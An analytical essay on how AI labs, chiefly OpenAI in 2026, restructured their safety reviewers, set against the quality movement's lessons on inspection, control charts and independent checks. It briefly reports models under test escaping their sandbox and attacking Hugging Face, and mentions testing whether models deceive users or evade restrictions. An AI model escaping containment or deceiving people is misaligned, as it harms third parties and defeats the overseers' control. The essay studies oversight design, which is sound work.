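# What the quality movement suggests about AI labs without separate safety inspectors

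## How AI labs reorganised their safety reviewers

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, employ safety reviewers to find out whether a new model could do serious harm. The reviewers test the model, assess its safeguards and advise the executives who decide whether to release it. During 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put its safety teams under an executive who also runs research, and divided its work on catastrophic risks among separate leads for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Its leaders argued that safety work does more good as part of model development than as a separate activity. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, advocates of the quality movement made much the same argument to manufacturers, campaigning for them to improve how they made products rather than sort good products from bad afterwards. Many factories acted on this argument, and their record can be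 compared with the labs' plans.

### What a safety reviewer does

The job has three parts, and a company can move one of them without touching the others.

Reviewers start by testing a version of the model, often with its refusals switched off. They give it tasks that show whether it could help someone do harm, such as breaking into a simulated company network or troubleshooting work with a dangerous virus. Other tests look at behaviour, for instance whether the model deceives its user or tries to get round its restrictions. Testers can easily underestimate a model's ability if they allow too little time or supply poor tools. Testing also continues after launch. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes assessing models before and after deployment, and calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

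Judging the safeguards is a different kind of work. They include trained refusals, filters that scan requests, limits on who gets access, and the sealed environment (the "sandbox") in which a lab runs risky tests. Once reviewers learn that a model can find unknown flaws in software, they must decide whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Tests help, but they cannot show how much remaining risk is too much.

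Someone then has to report the findings to the people who decide on release, early enough to affect the decision. This advice does not carry stop authority, the power to halt work or block a release without the consent of those who want it to proceed. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group to give such advice, and its board has had a Safety and Security Committee since May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee began with a 90-day evaluation of the company's processes and safeguards. In a later update on its safety practices, OpenAI promised that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams and that the full board would receive periodic briefings.

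A lab could place its testers among the model developers and still keep a separate channel for advising the board. It could also stop inviting its test team to launch meetings without moving the team, and the organisation chart would not show the change.

### The teams OpenAI closed between 2024 and early 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on ways to control hypothetical AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Its two heads, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and, according to Fortune, folded the remaining members into its broader research. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, of how many staff had left. He said that about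 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained by August. His estimate covers more than the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects, so part of the work continued after the team was dissolved.

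OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage. In October, Fortune (2024) described the team's task as thinking about policies that would help both the company and society prepare for AGI. Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years to work with fewer constraints, and the company moved the team's members to other groups.

OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred all seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had set up the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The team resembled Superalignment mostly in name, although Gizmodo took it for the apparent successor.

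Journalists often group these closures together. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and the later Preparedness team as three safety structures that OpenAI had dismantled. The list is a fair measure of how long safety teams last at the company, but a poor measure of how much inspection was lost. Superalignment did research on future systems, AGI Readiness gave policy advice, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission. Going by these descriptions, none of these teams had the routine job of testing models before launch. The reviewers who did that job were reorganised in the summer of 2026.

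### The merger of July 2026

On 10 July, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving and that the company was merging its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, under Glaese. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, so the merger strengthened an existing link between safety and research. The merger also affected the testers, because Heidecke's responsibilities had included the evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

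Chen gave two reasons. In a statement to Wired, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he said that safety work should be integrated with the development of the most advanced models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions on models, products and launches. He was promising that reviewers' advice would be heard sooner. His second reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them on shorter cycles, and so faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

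The second reason can support either side. A reviewer who has a week instead of a month benefits a good deal from working close to the model and knowing its history, but also works under the scrutiny of colleagues who are waiting to ship. Gizmodo's generous reading was that a young industry keeps discovering that it needs safety checks at different points. It noted that there was no direct evidence for the hostile reading, that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

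Experienced people left around the time of the merger. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, among those who had left as the company prepared to go public. One of its sources saw the wider executive departures as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. Even if that was so, new reviewers had to learn the work while the reporting lines above them were changing.

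### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and also designed ways to contain those risks. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, a rival lab, to run the team.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models under test had escaped their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The newspaper reported that senior staff within existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".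 Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected and apologised for the site's earlier story. Engadget understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Next Web printed the denial above its original article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides accept that individual leads are responsible for the separate subjects. Scandinaro, by The Next Web's account, now works on the narrower question of what self-improving AI would imply. The two sides disagree about whether the leads still work within a Preparedness team or now belong to other teams. The difference matters for risks that span subjects, since a model that is good at both hacking and improving itself may not worry anyone who looks at only one of those abilities. Before the denial, The Next Web complained that no single team now had an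 overview of the risks. OpenAI says Jain has one, though Jain also runs the rest of safety systems.

In early August, within weeks of the change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This counts in the company's favour, because somebody still had the standing to raise a concern and get a response. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so it may have come from the reviewers or from executives who happened to agree with them.

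The old team also combined design with inspection. People who design a containment method and then judge the remaining risk are partly assessing their own work, wherever they sit in the organisation.

### Greg Brockman's case for integration

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has argued for the new arrangement at greatest length. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported him as saying that advances in the technology call for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

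Brockman explained the reasoning in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before OpenAI announced its Astra model. He thinks safety, security and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) are becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". If so, a lab that leaves them to an examination at the end will keep finding problems when they are most expensive to fix. Brockman wants each treated as a requirement alongside capability, with its own standard, and wants them all to advance together. That requires teams "working together very tightly in a loop".

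Brockman's best illustration comes from chip design. OpenAI's engineers wrote the hardware design for their own chip in a form that could be verified, so, a month before a deadline, they could let an AI model keep adding optimisations without stopping to read each one, and studied them afterwards. An inspector who first sees the chip at the end cannot supply this assurance, because the designers have to build it in. His other example was security. OpenAI assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, and used Astra to find weaknesses and then help repair them, so that finding and fixing happened in one place. Speaking of chip suppliers, Brockman contrasted people who have been through the work themselves with those "sitting on the sidelines and throwing advice over the fence". The same contrast applies to safety reviewers. The Next Web, though critical of the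 reorganisation, conceded that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that many security organisations have moved their analysts next to the engineers for that reason.

OpenAI's recent history doesn't clearly support either side. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* highlighted his August statement that the Hugging Face incident had shown that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The error came before the reported break-up, while Preparedness still had its own head, so a dedicated team had not prevented it. Neither had closeness to the models, since the sandbox that failed was itself engineering work. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman why nobody had used a cyber-capable model to test OpenAI's own sandbox, given that the company had talked about such models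 in February. Brockman answered that OpenAI had started building a more secure sandbox early in the year, and that the weaker models of a few months before would have found much less.

Chip designers cannot dispute the result of hardware verification, but no comparable test shows whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough or whether a launch should wait. Integration therefore looks strongest for testing models and designing protections, and weakest for deciding on release, where much depends on whether reviewers are willing to bring bad news to a superior. After OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the researchers warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns.

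### Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

In August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google, by contrast, was moving its AI responsibility team of some 90 people out of Google DeepMind, the lab that builds its models, and into global affairs, which deals with governments and regulators. Critics feared the move would reduce the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats.

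Critics fear for reviewers' independence both when a company moves them closer to development and when it moves them away. Both fears can be reasonable, because reviewers can depend on the makers in several ways. The Google team, now in global affairs, no longer answers to the people whose models it examines, which is a gain. But it may find it harder to see those models early or to learn what the developers already suspect, and its new superiors have their own reason to prefer findings that are easy to defend in public.

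Anthropic and Meta have both published policies that leave decisions about a model's safety to people who also want the model to succeed. Under the scaling policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model's safeguards suffice, and the company gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Under Meta's framework for its most advanced models, published in February 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with other reviewers joining as needed, before a leadership group approves the model or asks for more work.

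Earlier changes at Microsoft and Meta affected the review of a wider range of harms, not only catastrophes. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles, but kept the central office that writes the rules. That November Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of the risk assessments that its staff had carried out on product changes.

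### The quality movement and its vocabulary

In the large factories of the early twentieth century, inspection departments at the end of the line separated good parts from bad. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the American telephone company's manufacturing arm, proposed monitoring the production process as well. Workers would measure small samples at intervals and plot the results on a chart, marked with limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. When a point fell outside the limits, they would look for the cause and remove it. Process control is the general name for measuring continually and correcting the causes of variation, so that few defects arise.

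The statistician W. Edwards Deming taught these methods in Japan from 1950 and urged managers to stop depending on mass inspection. Japanese manufacturers built on them, and Western managers adopted the ideas when Japanese cars and electronics began to win customers from American firms in the 1970s and 1980s. They usually adopted them as total quality management (TQM), a company-wide programme in which every department is responsible for the quality of its own work, including designers for their drawings, buyers for the parts they order, and the accounts office for its invoices.

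ISO 9001 developed alongside TQM but works differently. It is an international standard for a firm's quality management system, first published in 1987. The firm documents how it controls its work, keeps records and corrects what goes wrong. An outside auditor then visits, compares practice with the documents, and issues a certificate if they match. The certificate covers the management system, not the goods, so a certified pump maker may still sell pumps that leak.

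Suppose a technician at that pump maker pressure-tests each finished pump. If the technician reports to the production manager, who has to ship two hundred pumps by Friday, the factory has folded-in review, meaning checking by staff who belong to, or report through, the team that builds the product. If the technician belongs to a quality department that does not answer to production, the factory has separate inspection. The gauge, and perhaps the skill, is the same in both cases. The difference matters if ten pumps fail on Thursday evening and the production manager suggests testing them again at a lower pressure, because under folded-in review the technician would have to refuse their own boss.

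The result of an independent check does not depend on the makers' judgement, information, budget or schedule. Most checks are only partly independent. A technician in a pump factory's quality department still needs production to hand over every pump. An embedded assessor works inside an AI lab and is paid by an outside organisation, but sees only what the lab has agreed to show. Since July 2026, OpenAI's reviewers have reported through an executive who also leads research, which makes their work folded-in review. Once Google's responsibility team is inside global affairs, its reporting line will be closer to separate inspection, but how much it can check will depend on what DeepMind lets it see.

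## Why the quality movement wanted to stop relying on inspectors

The quality movement objected to relying on inspection at the end of the line, whether the inspector answered to production or to a separate quality department. A final pressure test will find most leaking pumps under either arrangement, but by then the factory has already paid to make them, and it must pay again to repair or replace them.

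Finding a fault late also makes its cause harder to trace. Shewhart (1931) pointed out in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* that final tests may take place long after the causes of a fault have stopped acting. If a bad delivery of rubber ruins the seals but the pumps don't leak until three weeks later, the factory will have used up the rubber and the engineers will have little left to investigate.

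Rejecting one pump also doesn't improve the next. Deming argued in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his *Out of the Crisis* (1986), that inspection, scrap and repair leave the process unchanged. He described a state office that issued ownership papers for cars. Its supervisor estimated that only one error in seven came back for correction, and that those alone cost the state $1 million a year. She wanted software to catch inconsistencies as the typists worked. Deming would have made the forms clearer and taught the typists what counted as an error before buying the software.

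Inspectors can also make workers careless. Deming described a factory that paid its operators by the piece. An operator who noticed a small defect had reason to pass it on and start the next piece, since an inspector would deal with it. The inspectors spent their days repairing the operators' defects, and so had become part of the production line. Every finished article went through two full inspections, and 7.5 percent still had major defects. These are a consultant's stories, chosen to make a point, so they show how inspection can fail but not how often it does.

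### Shewhart's control chart

Shewhart's figures for one type of telephone apparatus show how his chart works. Over twelve months inspectors examined 5,797 pieces, about 483 a month, and found 63 defective, an average of 1.09 percent. The monthly rate would vary by chance even if nothing in the factory changed. The standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average defect rate and n is the sample size. Here that is the square root of 0.0109 × 0.9891 / 483, or about 0.47 percentage points.

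Control charts normally have limits three standard deviations from the average. The upper limit is therefore 1.09 + 3 × 0.47, or about 2.5 percent. The lower limit would be below zero, so it doesn't apply. Ten of the twelve months were between 0.48 and 1.17 percent, but May reached 3.01 percent and October 2.80 percent. Both were above the upper limit, so an engineer should find out what was different in those months. Without them, the average would have been about 0.7 percent.

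A second type of apparatus had an equally bad month in February, when three of the 99 pieces inspected, or 3.03 percent, were defective. But inspectors examined only about 149 pieces of this type a month, and the smaller sample raises the upper limit to about 3.3 percent, so chance could easily have produced February's figure. A manager reading only the percentages would have looked for a cause in both cases, and in the second would probably have adjusted a process that was working as well as it could.

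Shewhart thought the limits had to work in practice, because theory alone could not justify them. In one trial his colleagues took 204 measurements of a cheaper insulating material and averaged them in groups of four. Several averages fell outside the limits. The engineers found and removed several causes, and in the next series every average fell inside. They kept looking for some time afterwards and found no more causes, so the chart had correctly indicated when to stop searching as well as when to start.

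Process control can also give assurance when final inspection would destroy the product. A fuse maker, for example, can't test whether a fuse will blow at the right current and then sell that fuse. The maker can only show that the process has been steady and that the sample fuses it tested worked as they should.

To get this assurance, a factory needs a steady stream of similar products, a measurement that matters, and people with the time and authority to change the process. According to the foreword to Shewhart's later lectures, removing the larger causes of variation was, in his experience, much harder than people thought and seemed to take many experiments.

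### Faults that workers cannot fix

Deming used the chart to decide who should act on defects. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) separated special causes, which affect a particular worker or machine, from common causes, which affect everyone in the system. He plotted a week's defect rates for 20 workers doing the same job, and all 20 fell within the limits around an average of 2 percent. No worker stood out, so replacing or scolding the worst would have achieved nothing. Only managers could reduce the 2 percent, by changing the materials, machines, lighting or design.

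In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming called it demoralising and costly to confront a worker with a defective item when that worker's output was already in statistical control. This is a serious criticism of inspection departments, which usually recorded faults by operator. One plant he visited had a count of the defective items each worker had made in a month, but not of the total items each had made.

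Deming added that it was "irrelevant" to these principles whether workers inspected their own output. His argument was about when a factory should measure and what it should do with the results. That gives managers a good reason to measure early and act on causes, but not a reason to put inspectors under the head of production.

### The worker's right to stop the line

A chart can only track what somebody has chosen to measure, but a worker may also notice a strange noise or a part that fits too tightly. Toyota gave its workers a way to act on what they noticed. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's account of the procedure. Any assembly line worker who sees something abnormal pulls an overhead rope or presses a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a signboard, called the andon, to summon the supervisor. The line keeps moving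 to the next fixed position before it stops, which gives the supervisor a little time to arrive.

Toyota's *Production System* describes workers pulling the cord for delays as well as poor quality. Toyota applies the same principle to machines. Its virtual factory tour defines *jidoka*, or autonomation, as stopping a machine automatically when something abnormal happens, so that nobody has to stand and watch it.

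When a worker pulls the cord, the line stops and someone who can help comes while the evidence is still there. This fails if the supervisor does not come, or if workers expect to suffer for pulling it. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, compared with about twice a week at Ford. Having fewer problems could lower a plant's count, but it can hardly explain a thousandfold difference between two car makers. Lean Blog also warns that responding quickly to the same problem every day does not fix it.

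The cord gives workers a limited kind of stop authority. They can halt the line without asking anyone, which usually causes a short delay. It does not give them the much larger power to block the launch of a new car.

### Source inspection and mistake-proofing

Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer who worked with Toyota, wanted inspection to happen before defects occurred. *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* (Little, 2017) describes his three kinds of inspection. Judgment inspection sorts good products from bad, as the pump technician does. Informative inspection feeds information about defects back to the process that made them, as a control chart does. Source inspection checks the conditions for the work before it begins. Shingo accepted that people would always make errors, but he believed a factory could "keep those errors from generating defects" (quoted in ChampionX's *Improving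 Quality*).

Mistake-proofing, *poka-yoke* in Japanese, is the usual way to do this. *A Brief Tutorial* describes a machine that welds nuts onto metal parts and would sometimes run without a nut in place. The engineers ran a wire through the machine's electrode, insulated so that it could touch only the nut. The machine now runs only when a nut completes an electrical circuit. This device checks every part at almost no cost, without anyone having to remember anything.

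Devices that depend on memory are weaker. In one of Shingo's own examples, workers sometimes left a spring out of a switch. The remedy was to lay the springs in a dish before assembly, so that a leftover spring would reveal the mistake. Baudin (2014) objects that a new worker, or one standing in for a sick colleague, is likely to skip the dish when the line is moving fast. He prefers devices that add no work, such as printer slots shaped to reject a cartridge of the wrong colour, because workers gain nothing by bypassing them.

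Even a perfect device guards only against errors that someone has thought of. The wire detects a missing nut but not a cracked one, because a cracked nut conducts electricity just as well as a sound one.

### Deming's third point and its exceptions

In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming condensed his advice to managers into 14 points. The third begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", according to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*. Deming wanted managers to remove the need for mass inspection by "building quality into the product in the first place".

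He objected to factories depending on inspection, but he still wanted them to inspect. At the piece-work factory, he expected to end up with fewer inspectors doing better inspection, and he wanted them to inspect instead of helping with production. In his 1971 paper, he described another case in which calculations showed that each inspector could reliably check only 60 items a day. Better supervision and physical conditions tripled that number. He did object to having a second inspector check items after the first, because each tends to rely on the other.

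Shewhart kept the final check too. In his diagram of an economical factory, inspections during production reduce cost, and every item goes through a final inspection to protect the consumer. Western Electric, where Shewhart had introduced his charts, told staff in *Inspection Procedures* that inspection "represents the user". Representing the user is a different purpose from improving the process, and it remains even when the process becomes steadier.

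Deming also allowed exceptions where mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable", a phrase Baudin (2012) quotes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*. One example was complex integrated circuits, where makers had to separate good chips from bad because nobody knew how to make every chip good. The other was calculation and paperwork in banks and insurance companies. Deming added that inspecting every item may keep total cost lowest for some products.

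People who quote the third point often forget the exceptions. In *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?*, published in Electronic Design, a chip engineer took Deming to be telling the semiconductor industry to stop testing and build everything perfectly. In the engineer's own work, 80 to 93 percent of a batch might pass the first test. The makers rejected the rest, packaged the good chips and tested them again. Deming would have agreed that this testing was necessary.

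The list of products and processes that still need inspection changes as people learn to control them. Baudin notes that online payment systems now settle ordinary household bills without a clerk checking them, but a customer moving $300,000 from Russia to the United States can expect someone to check. When he wrote, chips still needed inspection, and even the best car makers still tested every engine before assembly. Large AI models resemble chips in this respect, since OpenAI itself treats lessons from earlier models as only a partial guide to how later ones will behave.

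### When inspection pays for itself

Chapter 15 of *Out of the Crisis* gives a rule for deciding whether to inspect. Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one item, k2 the cost of letting a defective item through, and p the fraction of items that are defective. Inspecting everything costs k1 per item, while inspecting nothing costs an average of p × k2 per item. Inspecting everything is therefore cheaper when p is greater than k1/k2. Deming's full version also counts the cost of replacing a defective item, but the factory pays that either way, so it cancels out.

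Suppose an inspection costs $2 and an escaped defect costs $400. The threshold for inspecting is a defect rate of 2/400, or 0.5 percent. If 1 percent of items are defective, skipping inspection costs an average of $4 an item, so the factory should inspect everything. If 0.1 percent are defective, skipping inspection costs an average of 40 cents an item, so the factory should inspect nothing. Inspecting half the items costs the average of the two options, so it is never the cheapest choice.

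SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells Deming's example of a television maker that tested every circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing them all saved money only if more than 1 percent were bad. About 0.015 percent were. The company was wasting nearly 30 cents a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, and Deming put the loss at almost a tenth of the cost of manufacture.

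The threshold is much lower when an escaped fault would cost much more. If a review costs $1 million and an escaped fault would cost $100 billion, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. At a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss without a review is $10 million, ten times the cost of the review. The same rule that favored ending the television maker's tests would therefore favor doing this review.

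A company making this calculation for itself may get a different answer. The television maker paid for its own repairs. But if a company expects to pay only $1 billion of a $100 billion loss, with the public bearing the rest, its own threshold for review rises to 1 in 1,000, and it can rationally skip a review that everyone else would want.

The rule also depends on assumptions that people can easily leave out when they repeat it. Deming assumed that the factory would test the finished product before it left, so in his version k2 is the cost of taking apart and repairing a product that fails inside the plant. His advice to inspect nothing applied to parts that would still be tested later. Baudin (2017) uses the broader "cost of accepting a defective" in the formula, which extends it to faults that reach a customer. Deming thought the cost of those faults could be enormous and that nobody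 could estimate it, because it includes customers who never come back.

The simple rule also assumes that inspection catches every fault. If it catches only a fraction d, the saving from inspecting is p × d × k2, and the threshold becomes k1/(d × k2). Deming thought that people checking paperwork might find only half the errors. Inspection that caught half the faults would double the thresholds, to 1 percent in the $400 case and 1 in 50,000 in the $100 billion case. Even a weak review is therefore worth its cost when the stakes are high enough.

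Finally, the factory must know p, and the process must be stable enough for last month's p to apply next month. Deming warned managers not to default to "no inspection" when they lack this knowledge. Even a factory that skips routine inspection should keep examining small samples to confirm that the process has not changed. For unpredictable processes, he recommended rules from a 1982 dissertation by Joyce Orsini. Under these rules, the factory inspects everything if k2 is at least 1,000 times k1. If k2 is between 10 and 1,000 times k1, it tests 200 items and inspects the rest only if any of the 200 is defective. If k2 is less than 10 times k1, it inspects nothing. If the processes in the two worked cases were unpredictable, the factory would test a sample of 200 for the $400 defect and inspect everything for the $100 billion fault.

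### Rare faults

Samples are unreliable even when faults are common. Shewhart considered a batch of 100 pieces, five of them defective. If an inspector tests 50 pieces and accepts the batch when no more than one of those is defective, the batch passes 18 percent of the time.

A sample shows almost nothing when faults are rare. A typical month's sample of Shewhart's telephone apparatus contained about five defective pieces, enough for a bad month to stand out. Suppose instead that one item in 10,000 is faulty and the factory tests 300. The chance that all 300 are good is 0.9999 to the power of 300, or about 97 percent. Only 3 percent of samples would contain a fault, so the factory would have to test about 34 samples, on average, to find one. If the process then became ten times worse, 74 percent of samples would still be clean, so the chart would usually give no sign of the change.

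A clean sample supports only a modest claim. If the true fault rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be about 5 percent. A factory with 300 clean trials can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that its fault rate is below about 1 percent, which is a hundred times the rate in the example. In general, n clean trials put the upper bound at roughly 3/n. Showing that a fault rate is below the 1-in-100,000 threshold would therefore take about 300,000 clean trials, all under the conditions in which people will use the product. The factory would have to start the count again after a significant change to the product.

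One way manufacturers get around this is to measure something that changes gradually instead of counting failures, as Shewhart's colleagues did with electrical resistance. A pump maker who charts the thickness of the housings will see them getting thinner long before a pump bursts. But to estimate a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000 from those measurements, the engineers must know how often extreme values occur, and they have seen few or none. They must also know that thin housings are the reason pumps burst. If the pumps will burst for a reason nobody has considered, the engineers are measuring the wrong thing, and someone has to examine the design for ways it could fail.

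## What a second, independent check adds

The engineers who designed a pump can search the drawings for ways it might burst, but they will probably overlook whatever they overlooked the first time. Someone else may notice it, which is the most familiar reason for an independent check. Makers who expect a check may also take more care beforehand, even if the checker finds nothing. A checker can also give the people in charge an honest account when the makers have reasons to slant theirs. A checker who does one of these jobs well may still do another badly. For example, an auditor might notice every leak but leave half of them out of the report, which would then be of little use to a regulator.

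### How often two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose two technicians test the same pumps and each misses 20 percent of the faulty ones. If their misses are unrelated, the second technician misses 20 percent of the faulty pumps that the first missed, so 4 percent of all faulty pumps get past both. If they always miss the same pumps, the second technician adds nothing and 20 percent still get through.

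Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Let m1 and m2 be the fractions of faults that each checker misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The chance that both miss a fault is

m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1 − m1)m2(1 − m2))

The first term is the probability that both miss if their misses are unrelated. The second comes from the definition of correlation, which is the excess of the joint miss probability over the first term, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability m is √(m(1 − m)). For the two technicians, the product of the standard deviations is 0.16, so if ρ is 0.5, the probability that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 percent.

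At that correlation, the second technician catches only 40 percent of the faults that the first let through, compared with 80 percent if their misses were unrelated. So under Deming's k1/k2 rule, the second test would have to cost half as much to be worth doing. The factory would do equally well with a second technician who missed 60 percent of faults, as long as those misses were unrelated to the first technician's, because 0.2 × 0.6 is also 12 percent. The correlation can be negative if the second technician concentrates on the faults that the first is bad at finding. At −0.25, two technicians who each miss 20 percent of faults would together catch all of them.

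This bears on Greg Brockman's argument for having OpenAI's safety reviewers work closely with its developers. Reviewers who know a model's history should miss less, but they may also come to miss the same things as the developers. Suppose the developers miss 20 percent of faults and a distant reviewer misses 40 percent, independently of them. Together they miss 8 percent. If working closely halves the reviewer's miss rate to 20 percent but raises ρ, the correlation between their misses, from 0 to 0.5, together they miss 12 percent, even though the reviewer alone misses fewer faults. These numbers are invented, and at any ρ below 0.25 the close reviewer would be the better choice. Still, a lab can't show that working closely is better just by showing that its reviewers have become more skilled.

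### Why checkers miss the same things

Two technicians can miss the same faults without ever speaking to each other. Suppose one fault in ten is of a kind that neither has learned to recognise, and each misses one in nine of the rest at random. Each then misses 20 percent of all faults, and about 11 percent get past both, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44. A third technician with the same training would reduce that 11 percent only to about 10, and hiring more like them would never bring it below 10. Adding one person who could recognise the unfamiliar kind of fault would catch most of the faults that remained.

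Shared tools and data have the same effect as shared training. If a gauge reads too high, everyone who uses it will pass the same weak pumps, and two engineers who study the same repair records will both miss a failure that nobody recorded. Shared assumptions, such as the belief that pumps burst only when the housing is thin, are harder to spot.

Two checkers with the same boss may both hurry in the week a delivery is late. They may also learn which findings the boss dislikes and stop looking for them. A technician from the quality department has a different boss, who would probably hurry them in a different week.

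Small influences shared across many checks can make the combined result much less reliable. In *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), Deming considered inspectors who each examine 51 items to estimate how many are defective. One inspector's results tend to be slightly similar because the same eyesight and lighting affect them all. A correlation of only 0.04 between those results triples the variance of the estimate, so the 51 items provide no more information than 17 items examined by 17 different inspectors. For the same reason, a long list of tests by one team with one set of tools is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

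Factories can estimate ρ by slipping pumps with known faults onto the line and counting how many each technician misses and how many both miss. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

### Deming's objection to double inspection

Deming thought that adding a second inspector could make both worse, because neither would feel responsible for a fault that got through. The first passes a doubtful item because someone else will look at it, and the second assumes the first would have caught anything serious.

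One careful technician working alone misses 20 percent. By the formula, if two technicians' misses are unrelated, each would have to slip to missing about 45 percent before the pair did no better than that. If ρ is 0.5, each would only have to slip to about 31 percent. Deming's objection therefore has much more force against two colleagues doing the same job in the same way than against two people who work separately.

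Experimental evidence on the value of a second inspector is thin. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) used an optimisation program to compare ways of combining two inspectors' verdicts. Two inspectors did better than one, and the method of combining their verdicts changed performance by only 5 to 10 percent. But the program gave each inspector the best possible balance of rewards and penalties, while real inspectors who become careless do so because their incentives are poor.

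*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) came closer to a real test. Professional developers inspected code for a commercial product they were writing, and the researchers varied the number of reviewers and whether one team or two inspected each piece. Neither change significantly improved the rate at which inspections found defects. When two-person teams inspected in turn, with repairs in between, the stage before the team meeting took about four weeks instead of two, because the second inspection was hard to schedule.

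That result favours Deming, although it doesn't show that the reviewers were relying on each other to catch defects. They were working on the same product and may have had the same blind spots. Either way, the experiment gives a lab little reason to expect that adding a second reviewer from the same development team will halve its escaped defects.

Managers can reduce both problems. They can hide the first result from the second checker, or ask the second checker to test something different. They can also use the second check to grade the first, so that an inspector who relaxes is likely to be caught. A trial with pollution auditors in India, described below, tested this last method.

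### Workplace inspections and injuries

It is hard to tell whether inspections make employers more careful, because regulators often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injury rates at these workplaces are already high before the visit, and they usually fall after a bad year even without one. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, inadvertently avoided this problem by picking some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection.

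*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. The researchers matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in size when there were several. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and that the cost of their injury claims fell by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They detected no harm to the firms' sales, employment or survival.

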